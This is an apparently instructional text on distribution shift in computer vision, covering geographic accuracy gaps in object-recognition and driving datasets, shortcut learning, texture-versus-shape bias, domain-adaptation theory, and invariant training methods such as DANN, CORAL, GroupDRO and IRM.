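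Some of the difference in car size between datasets comes from labelling rules. Waymo labels vehicles of all kinds as cars, which raises its average size. Argoverse counts the Ford F-Series pickup as a car, whereas nuScenes labels some of these pickups as trucks. The sensors also differ, and Waymo has about ten times as many lidar points per car as nuScenes. But correcting for size helped much less between American datasets and sometimes lowered scores. This supports the view that real differences between German and American cars account for much of the effect.

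### Roads and traffic

Indian streets differ from German ones in lane markings and traffic, as well as in vehicle size. Varma and colleagues note that datasets such as Cityscapes assume clearly marked lanes, a few well-defined kinds of road user and strict obedience to traffic rules. Their Indian dataset has 34 classes, and leading segmentation models scored much lower on it than on Cityscapes. *IDD-3D* (Dokania, Abdul Hafez and colleagues, 2022) later added 12,000 labelled lidar frames of Indian traffic, in which the types, density and positions of objects vary widely.

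Some of the vehicles have no correct label in the source dataset. Cityscapes has no class for auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in Indian cities, so a model trained on it has to label them as something else, even if its features are perfect. Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, note that even models built on vision foundation models usually recognise only the classes in their training labels. An open-vocabulary model compares image features with class names written as text, so a developer can add "auto-rickshaw" to the list without labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues found that these comparisons become less reliable as the domain shift grows. Their benchmark includes unfamiliar regions, bad weather and roadworks.

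Traffic signs also vary by country. Warning signs are usually red-bordered triangles in Europe and yellow diamonds in the United States, a clear example of design shift. Driving on the other side of the road matters less for labelling pixels, because a road keeps the same label when the image is mirrored. Developers often mirror training data at random, as Wang and colleagues did with their lidar scans, so that the data include both arrangements. But mirroring does not teach a system which lane oncoming traffic will use, and it reverses the writing on signs.

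### Household objects

Photographs of household objects cover many more countries than driving data does. The Dollar Street collection records the country and monthly income of the household in each photograph. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used 20,455 of these images, from 54 countries, to test five commercial recognition services and one network trained on public data. People judged whether any of a system's five most confident answers matched the label.

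DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on photos of household objects from different countries. All six were about 10% less accurate for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. Accuracy was about 15 points higher on objects from the United States than on objects from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Every system's top prediction for a photo of soap in a Nepali home was "food". DeVries and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to differences in the objects themselves and in their surroundings, such as toothbrushes in homes without bathrooms.

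Some errors come from what the labels mean. Dollar Street often labels objects by their function, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot that keeps food cool. A system that answers "pot" is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object. This is concept shift, because the same pot in another kitchen would be labelled "cooking pot".

The way people photograph objects may differ too. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators marked how roughly 14,000 Dollar Street images differed from typical examples of their class in pose, size and obstruction, as well as in type of object. In *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) controlled the photography instead. They paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, and told them to use good light, avoid obstructions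 and fill at least a quarter of the frame with the object.

Even on these clear images, accuracy varied by region. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. Its accuracy was 85.8% for Europe and 78.7% for Africa. The differences were larger for some objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia. For 31 of the 40 kinds of object, accuracy in at least one region differed from the overall figure by more than chance would normally explain.

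### Whether better models have closed the gap

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 models of very different quality. For each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet, models gained about 1.4 points on average on three standard tests of generalisation, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. On Dollar Street they gained about half a point. Accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European households as for African ones, so the gap between them widened. The best CLIP model in the study had a gap of 17.0 points, compared with an average of 14.5 for the older ResNets.

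However, Richards and colleagues found no such widening on GeoDE. Accuracy rose at similar rates in all regions, and better ImageNet scores did not predict a larger or smaller gap. The widening on Dollar Street may partly reflect the low accuracy of weaker models, since a model that gets few objects right in any region cannot have a large gap. One standard model in the study scored only 23.5% on Dollar Street overall, which leaves weaker models little room for differences between regions. The evidence that general progress failed to close the gap is stronger than the evidence that it widened the gap.

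Robustness to simulated corruptions did not help much either. Richards and colleagues tested five training techniques for making networks more robust, including AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image. None reduced a ResNet-50's gap by as much as two points on either dataset, and several increased it on one of them.

More recent evidence is limited but agrees. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) found that CLIP was still less accurate on Dollar Street images from poorer households. The project added labels giving each object's function, such as "object used for sleeping" for a bed, and its ordinary name, such as "straw mat". Using the functional labels reduced the accuracy gap between income groups by a median of 6 points. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) also describes CLIP's accuracy as falling with income, but it relies on a measurement from 2023. CLIP dates from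 2021, so these results do not show how large the gap is in the much larger vision-language models of 2026.

### Place or income

Poor households are more common in some countries than in others, so differences in income might explain a gap in accuracy between countries. To separate the two, DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the 2,221 Dollar Street images from India. Accuracy still rose with income, so income, or something that goes with it, matters even within one country. They conclude that both income and place affect accuracy, although this test could only show the effect of income.

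CLIP's regional scores on GeoDE suggest that place matters as well as income. Most of GeoDE's East Asian images come from China, Japan and South Korea, and most of its images from the Americas come from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. CLIP scored 79.9% on the East Asian images and 84.4% on those from the Americas, but if national income were the whole explanation, it should have done at least as well on the East Asian ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the photographers' own incomes might not follow national averages.

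The way developers collect images is probably one reason that vision models perform differently in different places. DeVries and colleagues mapped the photographs in ImageNet and two other large datasets and found few from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia relative to those regions' populations. Developers had also usually found the images by searching in English. A Flickr search for "wedding" returns visibly different pictures in English and in Hindi, so a dataset built from English searches can omit much of what a class looks like elsewhere.

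Richards and colleagues measured a gap of only 6.5 points on GeoDE for the same CLIP model that had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street. Dollar Street includes households with as little as $27 a month, whereas GeoDE's contributors had a smartphone and paid work through an app. This income difference may explain part of the contrast, as may GeoDE's stricter photography rules and simpler set of classes.

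### Camera traps and satellite images

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice. One of its datasets, iWildCam, consists of photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. A model learns to recognise 182 species from about 130,000 photographs taken by 243 traps, and then has to recognise them in photographs from 48 other traps (*Improving Baselines in the Wild*, 2021).

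In GeoNet's terms, this is mostly context and prior shift. A zebra looks much the same at every camera trap, but the vegetation, viewing angle and mix of species differ. The main score is macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one species, and macro F1 averages it over all species with equal weight, as mIoU averages IoU over classes.

In FMoW, another WILDS dataset, a model must assign satellite images to 62 kinds of building or land use, such as shopping malls. *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) uses the standard division, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, and reports accuracy in the world region where the model does worst. The test therefore combines a change of time with differences between places. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) describes a different division, with test images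 from 17 countries absent from training. That would be a stricter test of geography, and results from the two set-ups would not be comparable.

Average accuracy can hide a failure in one region. Suppose a model is 30% accurate in a region that supplies 5% of the test images, and 55% accurate elsewhere. Its average accuracy is about 54%. If a new model raises accuracy elsewhere to 58% but lowers it to 25% in that region, the average still rises to about 56%. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports that its fine-tuning method improved four CLIP-based models on FMoW, but it measures overall accuracy, so accuracy in the weakest region may not have improved.

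### Adding data from the missing places

Adding more images of the usual kind has not closed the gap. Richards and colleagues found no reduction in it from larger models or training sets, though their error bars were too wide to show a clear trend in either direction. Kalluri and colleagues found that networks pretrained on up to 3.6 billion images and then fine-tuned on American photographs still did much worse on Asian photographs than networks fine-tuned on Asian ones.

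Training on images from the missing regions helps. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained the last layer of a network on 38,353 ImageNet pictures, then replaced 29,820 of them with GeoDE pictures from all six regions. Accuracy on separate GeoDE images rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe, so the gap between them fell from 7.2 points to 3.3. But Europe's gain of 20 points suggests much of the improvement came from matching GeoDE's style of photography. On Dollar Street, which has a different style, average accuracy over 13 shared classes rose from 60% to 69%, although accuracy fell for dustbins, stoves and medicine.

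Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of another network on Dollar Street. The gap between regions on new Dollar Street images fell from 17.1 points to 5.5, while average accuracy rose from 23% to 77%. An increase that large must come partly from learning Dollar Street's classes and labelling rules. On GeoDE, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, and accuracy rose by 11.5 points. This result is better evidence about geography, because the network had not trained on any GeoDE images.

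Cost limits how many geographically diverse images can be collected. GeoDE's pictures cost $1.08 each, much more than pictures copied from the web. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that training on images from a given region raised accuracy more in that region than in Europe, and that accuracy was still rising when they had used all their images. But the way people take the pictures also matters. When testing on Dollar Street, they needed 3,000 GeoDE images to match a model trained on 250 Dollar Street images, although both collections cover much of the world.

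## Why a model learns rules that hold only in its training conditions

The network that was trained on American photographs and labelled an Asian kitchen "art studio" had relied on the background, which probably predicted the labels well in its training photographs. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) lowers only the average loss on the training images. Training therefore tends to strengthen the network's use of any feature that helps to predict the labels in those images, whether or not it will still predict them in another country or after dark.

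### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that scores well on ordinary benchmarks but fails when conditions change. It gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes can appear anywhere, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned to classify them by their position.

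At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing it on pictures with the same arrangement would not show which rule it had learned, and nothing in the data indicates that shape is the intended one.

The network's design also affects which rule it learns. This one was fully connected, so it had a separate weight for every pixel and could easily learn that a corner matters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the shortcut.

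Photographs contain similar regularities. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

Camera traps allow a more careful test. A trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and each place has its own mix of species. A network can therefore do fairly well by recognising the place and predicting an animal that is common there. Beery and colleagues trained a network on 13,553 images from ten locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They tested it on images from the same locations on other days, and on images from nine new locations in the same region.

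| Input to the network | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping the image to the animal removed most of the background and roughly halved the error at both training and new locations. But the error at new locations was still more than double the error at training locations, so the distant background cannot explain the whole gap. The crops still show some of the surrounding vegetation, and the lighting, camera and viewing angle also differ between locations. Label shift probably explains little, because the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets.

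Extra images from the same locations did not help much. Accuracy on cropped animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images from each location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. More pictures of the same ten backgrounds do little to stop a network from relying on those backgrounds.

The models generalised to new locations better when detecting animals than when classifying them. Average precision for detection fell from about 77 at the training locations to about 71 at new ones. When Beery and colleagues counted only the most confident detection in each burst of frames, average precision was about 85 at both.

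Background can be useful evidence when the animal is a blur in the dark, and a biologist who knew the site would use it too. But the network was trained on only ten sites. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *WildIng* (2026) tests recognition on images from both the American Southwest and the Serengeti.

Not every failure in new conditions comes from a shortcut, since batch normalisation can make a sound rule fail too.

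### Texture and shape

Rain, snow and darkness can change how an object's surface looks without changing its outline, so a network that recognises objects by their surfaces could fail in these conditions.

To find out which cue networks use, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. CNNs are convolutional neural networks. The pictures came from style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the local patterns of another. People and networks assigned 1,280 of them to one of 16 classes. The score, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

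shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, and ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. Three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

One reason may be that classifying ImageNet pictures hardly requires shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that combined evidence from separate patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. After training on these pictures, the patch network scored 10.0% on new pictures of the same kind, while ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. The retrained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, which shows that the architecture can use shape. It was also more accurate than the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary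 ImageNet pictures under almost every distortion they tested, except blur.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In the cue-conflict pictures, the texture also fills the background, so it takes up more space than the shape, and it includes fragments of outlines. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

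Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when the image was cut into a 3 × 3 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts of objects, it kept only 28%, whereas people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. It may rely on local shape less than the 28% suggests, because shuffling also adds artificial edges that no training photograph contains. A ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62%, so the weakness depends heavily on training.

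The two studies disagree about texture, but both suggest that the original ResNet-50 recognised objects more from small details than from their overall shape. The features a model relies on also depend on its task. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also found that people often disagreed about which textures the pictures showed. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes instead of 16, their top answer matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, so about three-quarters of answers matched neither. Shape bias is also a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

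Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for shape and texture, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct class. On this test, ResNet-50's texture preference score was 0.49, which means almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures.

Kim and colleagues examined six larger models: three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and three of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. On the original test, all three DINOv2 models significantly preferred shape, but only one OpenCLIP model did. On the new test, all six did. Significance tests don't show how close the models come to people's 95.9%.

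Language may make models rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape in image encoders trained with language guidance, although on a small set of pictures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) extended the original test to commercial vision-language models such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old. It is also unclear how much a preference for shape helps in fog or at night. Kim and colleagues compared their scores with accuracy on ImageNet itself, where the better networks made more use of both cues.

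### Why validation cannot choose between rules

Training a large network can produce many different models with almost the same source error. Which one a developer gets depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the training images. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not specify which model the developer wants. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some ImageNet-C corruptions.

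A larger validation set from the source domain would not solve this. It would measure source accuracy more precisely, but it could not distinguish between two networks with the same source accuracy. In the example of stars and moons, the rule based on shape and the rule based on position would still give the same answers on a million more pictures with the same arrangement.

Choosing between such networks requires images from another domain. Beery and colleagues held one location out of training and saved two versions of each network, the one that did best at the training locations and the one that did best at the held-out location. They used the second version for tests at new locations, and the choice of held-out location made little difference. This method works when the extra domain resembles the eventual target, so images from a second German city in clear weather would not help much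 in choosing a network for night driving.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Under some conditions, theory can limit how much worse a model does in a new domain. The best-known result is from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010) by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. It applies to tasks with two classes, such as "person" and "no person", and to a set H of possible rules, such as all the functions that one network can compute with different parameters. For every rule h in H,

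target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The source error is the share of source images that h gets wrong. The divergence d measures how differently the rules in H can behave in the two domains. Any two rules disagree on some share of source images and some share of target images, and d is twice the largest difference between these shares across all pairs of rules in H. Estimating d requires images from both domains but no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves, so it is small if one rule can do well in both domains.

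Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of daytime images and a developer wants to use it at dusk. The two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between day and dusk disagree on 5% of daytime images and 20% of dusk images, so half the divergence is 0.15. The rule with the lowest combined error mislabels 1% of images in each domain, so λ is 0.02. The classifier's error at dusk is then at most 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.22.

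The proof is short. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong on a target image, then either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on target images.
2. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree on source images.
3. On a source image, h and h* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

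Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

For real networks, the bound is usually too loose to certify anything. A large network can compute many different functions, so H very probably contains two rules that agree on almost all bright images and disagree on almost all dark ones. Half the divergence between day and night is then close to 1, so the bound only limits the error to at most about 100%. The trained network may do far better, but the bound depends on the worst pair of rules in H.

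Nobody can measure λ without target labels, because it includes the error of a rule on the target domain. A developer with enough target labels could measure the model's error directly. Researchers usually assume that λ is small, which is reasonable if people can label both kinds of image by the same rules. Under concept shift, however, λ may not be small. If two domains contain the same images but 10% of them have opposite labels, every rule is wrong about those images in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.1. In domain generalisation, d is also unknown, because the developer has no target images.

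Despite these problems, the bound has influenced many training methods, which try to reduce d by making source and target features hard to tell apart.

### How many training domains are enough

A developer who trains a model on several domains can reject rules that work in only some of them. The guarantee by Blanchard and colleagues requires the number of domains to grow without limit. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) look for a finite number that is enough. They also aim for an error below some threshold in almost every new domain, rather than a low average error across new domains.

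A toy case shows why the training objective matters. One rule has a 30% error rate in every domain, while another has no errors in half the domains and a 50% error rate in the rest, for an average of 25%. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the second rule because its average error is lower, although it does no better than chance in half the domains. Training on more domains makes ERM more likely to choose this rule, because its average error over the training domains approaches 25%.

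ERM's choice is correct for the original problem of low expected loss. But if the bad half consists of night drives, a safety-minded developer might well prefer 30% error everywhere. Dwork and colleagues therefore use min-max training, which picks the rule with the lowest error in its worst training domain. In the toy case, it picks the steady rule if the training set includes at least one bad domain. With five domains drawn at random, the chance that none is bad is 1 in 32.

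In general, the number of training domains needed to generalise to new ones depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension. Suppose a rule succeeds in a domain if its error is below 25% and fails if its error is above 30%. A set of domains is shattered if the available rules can produce every possible combination of successes and failures on it. Shattering fog, night and snow would require eight rules, including one that succeeds in fog and at night but fails in snow. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set. When it is large, success in many domains can be weak evidence of success in the others.

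With n training domains and dimension k, min-max training fails in at most a fraction of about k(log n)²/n of new domains, up to a constant factor and a small allowance for an unlucky sample. This bound requires that some available rule does well in every domain, and that the training domains are drawn at random from the same distribution as the new ones. If all the domains are similar enough, k is at most 1. Noon streets in neighbouring German cities might be nearly similar enough, but day and night are not, because they have almost no images in common.

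The theory does not yet give a number for driving. Dwork and colleagues prove that k is finite for any set of rules that a method can learn from a single domain, but their general upper limit on k grows with the complexity of the set and would be enormous for a large network. They acknowledge that k itself is usually hard to compute. Also, the conditions in a driving dataset aren't random draws, because somebody chose where and when to record.

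Experiments suggest that a handful of training domains can be too few for a model to generalise to new ones. Beery and colleagues varied the number of camera-trap locations in training from two to ten and found that adding locations did not clearly improve performance at new ones. They expected that training on far more than ten would narrow the gap in performance between familiar and new locations.

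### What generalisation requires

In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) distinguish the conditions a model must meet to work in every domain from those that would guarantee that it does. They treat an image as the product of causal factors, which determine the label, and environmental factors, which are only correlated with it. In a camera-trap photo, the animal's body is a causal factor and the vegetation is an environmental one.

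They identify two necessary conditions. The model must perform as well as possible in every training domain, and its features must keep all the image's information about the causal factors. If the features omit the shape of the ears because the background was enough to classify the training images, no classifier using those features can recover that information.

A model can be optimal in all its training domains and still rely on the background. To guarantee success, Vuong and colleagues require one of the following as well:

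- the features contain the causal information and nothing that varies with the environment;
- the training domains cover every combination of causal and environmental factors, such as every species in front of every background;
- the model stays optimal under every change to an image that leaves the causal factors alone.

With only a few training domains, nobody can check whether any of these conditions holds. Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods undermine a necessary condition while trying to satisfy one of these, for instance by discarding useful features along with the environmental ones.

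They also argue that combining several networks helps because different networks keep different information. Across five benchmark datasets, ERM had an average accuracy of 63.3%, while SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over part of its training, reached 66.9%. On camera-trap images, ERM scored 46.1% and SWAD 50.0%. The gain fits the argument but does not confirm it, since most earlier work explains such gains by the shape of the loss function around the averaged parameters.

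This explanation rests on two premises, and weather and geography tend to break different ones. One premise, label-identifiability, is that two objects that need different labels cannot produce the same image. Thick fog and darkness violate it when they completely hide a pedestrian, because the image is then the same with or without the person. The premise mostly holds in lighter fog or on a lit street. It also holds for most objects from other countries in clear photographs, but not for a pot that one household uses for cooking and another as a refrigerator.

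Causal support means that the training domains together include every form the causal factors can take. This mostly holds when the weather or lighting changes, since cars and people have the same shapes at night as by day. It often fails when the country changes, because a new country can have new types of vehicle, such as auto-rickshaws, and cars of unfamiliar sizes. If the driving data lack a type of vehicle, the model has to learn its appearance from other images, such as those used to pretrain its backbone.

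## Training for features that stay the same across domains

According to Vuong and colleagues, a model is guaranteed to generalise if it is optimal in every training domain and its features contain only causal information. Many training methods aim for such features, which researchers call invariant because their relation to the label is the same in every domain. Most of these methods need labelled images from several domains and a record of which domain each image came from.

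### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made an artificial task that separates invariant features from the rest. They divided MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They then switched 25% of the labels at random, so that even a perfect reading of the digit matches the label only 75% of the time, and coloured each digit red or green, depending on its label. The result, Coloured MNIST, has two training domains and one test domain.

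| Domain | Labels that shape predicts correctly | Labels that colour predicts correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First training domain | 75% | 80% |
| Second training domain | 75% | 90% |
| Test domain | 75% | 10% |

In the pooled training data, colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time. When colour and shape point to different labels, colour is correct in about 65% of cases, so the best rule for the pooled data always follows colour. That rule is correct 10% of the time in the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM that reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. The training figure is above 85% probably because the network memorised some of the images. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0% in the test.

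### The argument for invariance

The case for training on invariant features rests on three premises:

1. Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain.
2. Differences between the training domains reveal which features these are.
3. A model that uses only these features will work in new domains.

All three hold for the coloured digits. Shape has a stable relation to the label, the change from 80% to 90% shows that colour does not, and a model that uses only shape is unaffected when the colours reverse.

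Concept shift contradicts the premise that stable features exist. If the same object is a cooking pot in one household and a refrigerator in another, no feature of the photograph has a fixed relation to the label. Where stable features do exist, they may predict the label poorly. A feature that has the same value for every image is perfectly stable but useless. Even on the coloured digits, a model that ignores colour loses 10 points of accuracy in the training domains, so it will do worse than a model that uses colour if the new domains resemble the old ones.

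Whether training domains reveal the stable features depends on how many there are and how they differ. If colour had predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both training domains, it would have looked more reliable than shape. Even domains that differ can be misleading. Suppose that in one training domain, pictures of cows are on average 3 units brighter and 1 unit greener than the midpoint between cows and camels, while in the other they are 1 unit brighter and 3 units greener. The relation of brightness and greenness to the label changes between domains, but their sum is on average 4 units above the midpoint in both. A model could treat this sum as invariant and then misclassify a cow in a dark, bare yard.

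*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that linear models can rely on false combinations of features, which look invariant across the training domains but change in other domains. With E training domains and d environmental features, a false combination exists whenever E is no larger than d, provided the domains differ in independent ways. Training will favour a model that includes the false combination, because its training loss is lower than that of a model using only the truly invariant features. Each extra domain rules out one more false combination, and once E exceeds d, none remain except in degenerate cases. But E is unlikely to exceed d in driving datasets, which have only a few domains, because photographs have a great many environmental features.

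Rosenfeld and colleagues challenge the last premise by constructing a non-linear model that uses only the invariant features for images close to the training domains, but also uses the environmental features for all other images. On the training data, it matches the ideal invariant model almost perfectly. In a domain far enough from the training domains, it gives the same answers as an ERM model on nearly every image, and it can be wrong almost every time if the environmental correlations reverse there. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the problem would go away if the training domains covered every possible environment, but ERM should then do about as well.

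### Matching the distribution of features

The oldest of the main methods try to make features from different domains hard to tell apart, which reduces the divergence term in Ben-David's bound. Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues published the best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), in 2016. Each training step has four parts:

1. The backbone turns a batch of images from several domains into features.
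2. A classifier predicts the labels from the features, and the training algorithm adjusts both the classifier and the backbone to lower the label loss.
3. A second small network, the discriminator, predicts from the same features which domain each image came from. The algorithm adjusts the discriminator to lower its own loss.
4. The algorithm adjusts the backbone in the opposite direction, to raise the discriminator's loss.

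The backbone is trained to minimise the label loss minus a multiple of the discriminator's loss. If training succeeds, the discriminator does no better than chance at identifying an image's domain. In domain adaptation, the discriminator compares source images with unlabelled target images. Domain generalisation has no target images, so the discriminator can only compare the source domains with one another, and features from a new domain may not match.

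CORAL, by Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko (2016), replaces the discriminator with a direct measurement of how the domains' features differ. For each domain in the batch, the algorithm computes the covariance of every pair of features, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It then adds the squared differences between the domains' covariances to the label loss. The version that most comparisons use also penalises differences in the mean of each feature.

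Matching features perfectly across domains can still make a classifier inaccurate. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each image is a single number x. In the source domain, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −½. In the target domain, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 1½. The rule "label 1 if x is between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either domain.

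If the backbone adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their features match exactly. But the label is then 1 for numbers above ½ in the source domain and for numbers below ½ in the target domain. Any classifier that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so one with no source errors gets every target image wrong. In Ben-David's terms, the backbone has reduced the divergence to 0 but raised λ, the lowest combined error of any classifier, from 0 to 1.

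Something similar could happen between day and night. By day the sky is usually brighter than the buildings, but on a lit street at night it is darker. A backbone that aligned the bright parts of day and night images would match daytime skies with lit buildings.

Matching features across domains also forces errors when a class is more common in one domain than in another. Suppose that 10% of image crops from German streets and 40% of those from Indian streets show a motorcycle, and that the two sets of features match perfectly. Any classifier that uses these features will label the same share of crops "motorcycle" in both countries. If that share is 10%, it must be wrong about at least 30% of the Indian crops. If the share is 25%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the crops in each country. Whatever the share, the two countries' error rates add up to at least 30%.

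Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the combined error that also covers imperfect matching. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the result as a warning that, when label frequencies differ, aligning the features better makes the combined error worse. This is a serious objection for driving, since the mix of road users almost always changes from one country to another.

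One remedy is to match the features class by class, so that the features of motorcycles in one country only have to match those of motorcycles in the other. This is simple in domain generalisation, where all the training images have labels, but in adaptation the algorithm has to predict the target labels first. Class-by-class matching also assumes that each class looks the same in both places. Arjovsky and colleagues note that it could in principle solve Coloured MNIST, but would fail if one domain had more sevens than another, for example.

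### The worst domain and the shared classifier

GroupDRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves the features alone and changes how training combines the losses. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation. If Rₑ(f) is the average loss of model f in training domain e, GroupDRO looks for the model that minimises

maxₑ Rₑ(f).

In practice, the min-max training that Dwork and colleagues analysed gives every domain a weight, raises the weights of the domains with the largest losses after each batch, and minimises the weighted sum of the losses.

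GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on the worst training domain, does not solve Coloured MNIST. Colour is wrong for 10% of images in one training domain and 20% in the other, while shape is wrong for 25% in both, so GroupDRO also relies on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues explain that, under mild conditions, a solution to the worst-domain problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. Colour remains a good predictor however these two domains are weighted. GroupDRO can protect against a change in proportions, such as more night driving than in the training data, but not against a domain outside the range of the training ones.

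Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for that harder case. They divide a model into a feature extractor Φ and a classifier w that works from its features. IRM minimises the total loss while requiring the same w to be the best possible classifier for those features in every training domain. Shape meets this requirement because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both domains, whereas the best classifier for colour changes because colour is correct 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other.

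Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each domain again after every change to the features. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore treats the whole network as Φ, fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Multiplying the network's output by a number slightly above 1 makes its answers more confident, and multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 makes them less confident. The derivative is zero if neither change would lower the loss in that domain. λ, which is unrelated to the λ in Ben-David's bound, sets the weight of the penalty.

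A network that follows colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in the domain where colour is right 90% of the time, and the derivative of its cross-entropy loss there is −0.087. It is overconfident in the 80% domain, where the derivative is +0.087. The squares of these derivatives add up to a penalty of 0.015. A network that follows shape with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in both domains, so it has no penalty. Without the penalty, the colour network has the lower total loss, 0.85 against 1.12. When the penalty weight λ is above about 19, the shape network has the lower total.

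In the experiment, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test, where ERM reached 17.1%. IRM had not discarded colour completely, since it did about 4 points worse in the test than in training.

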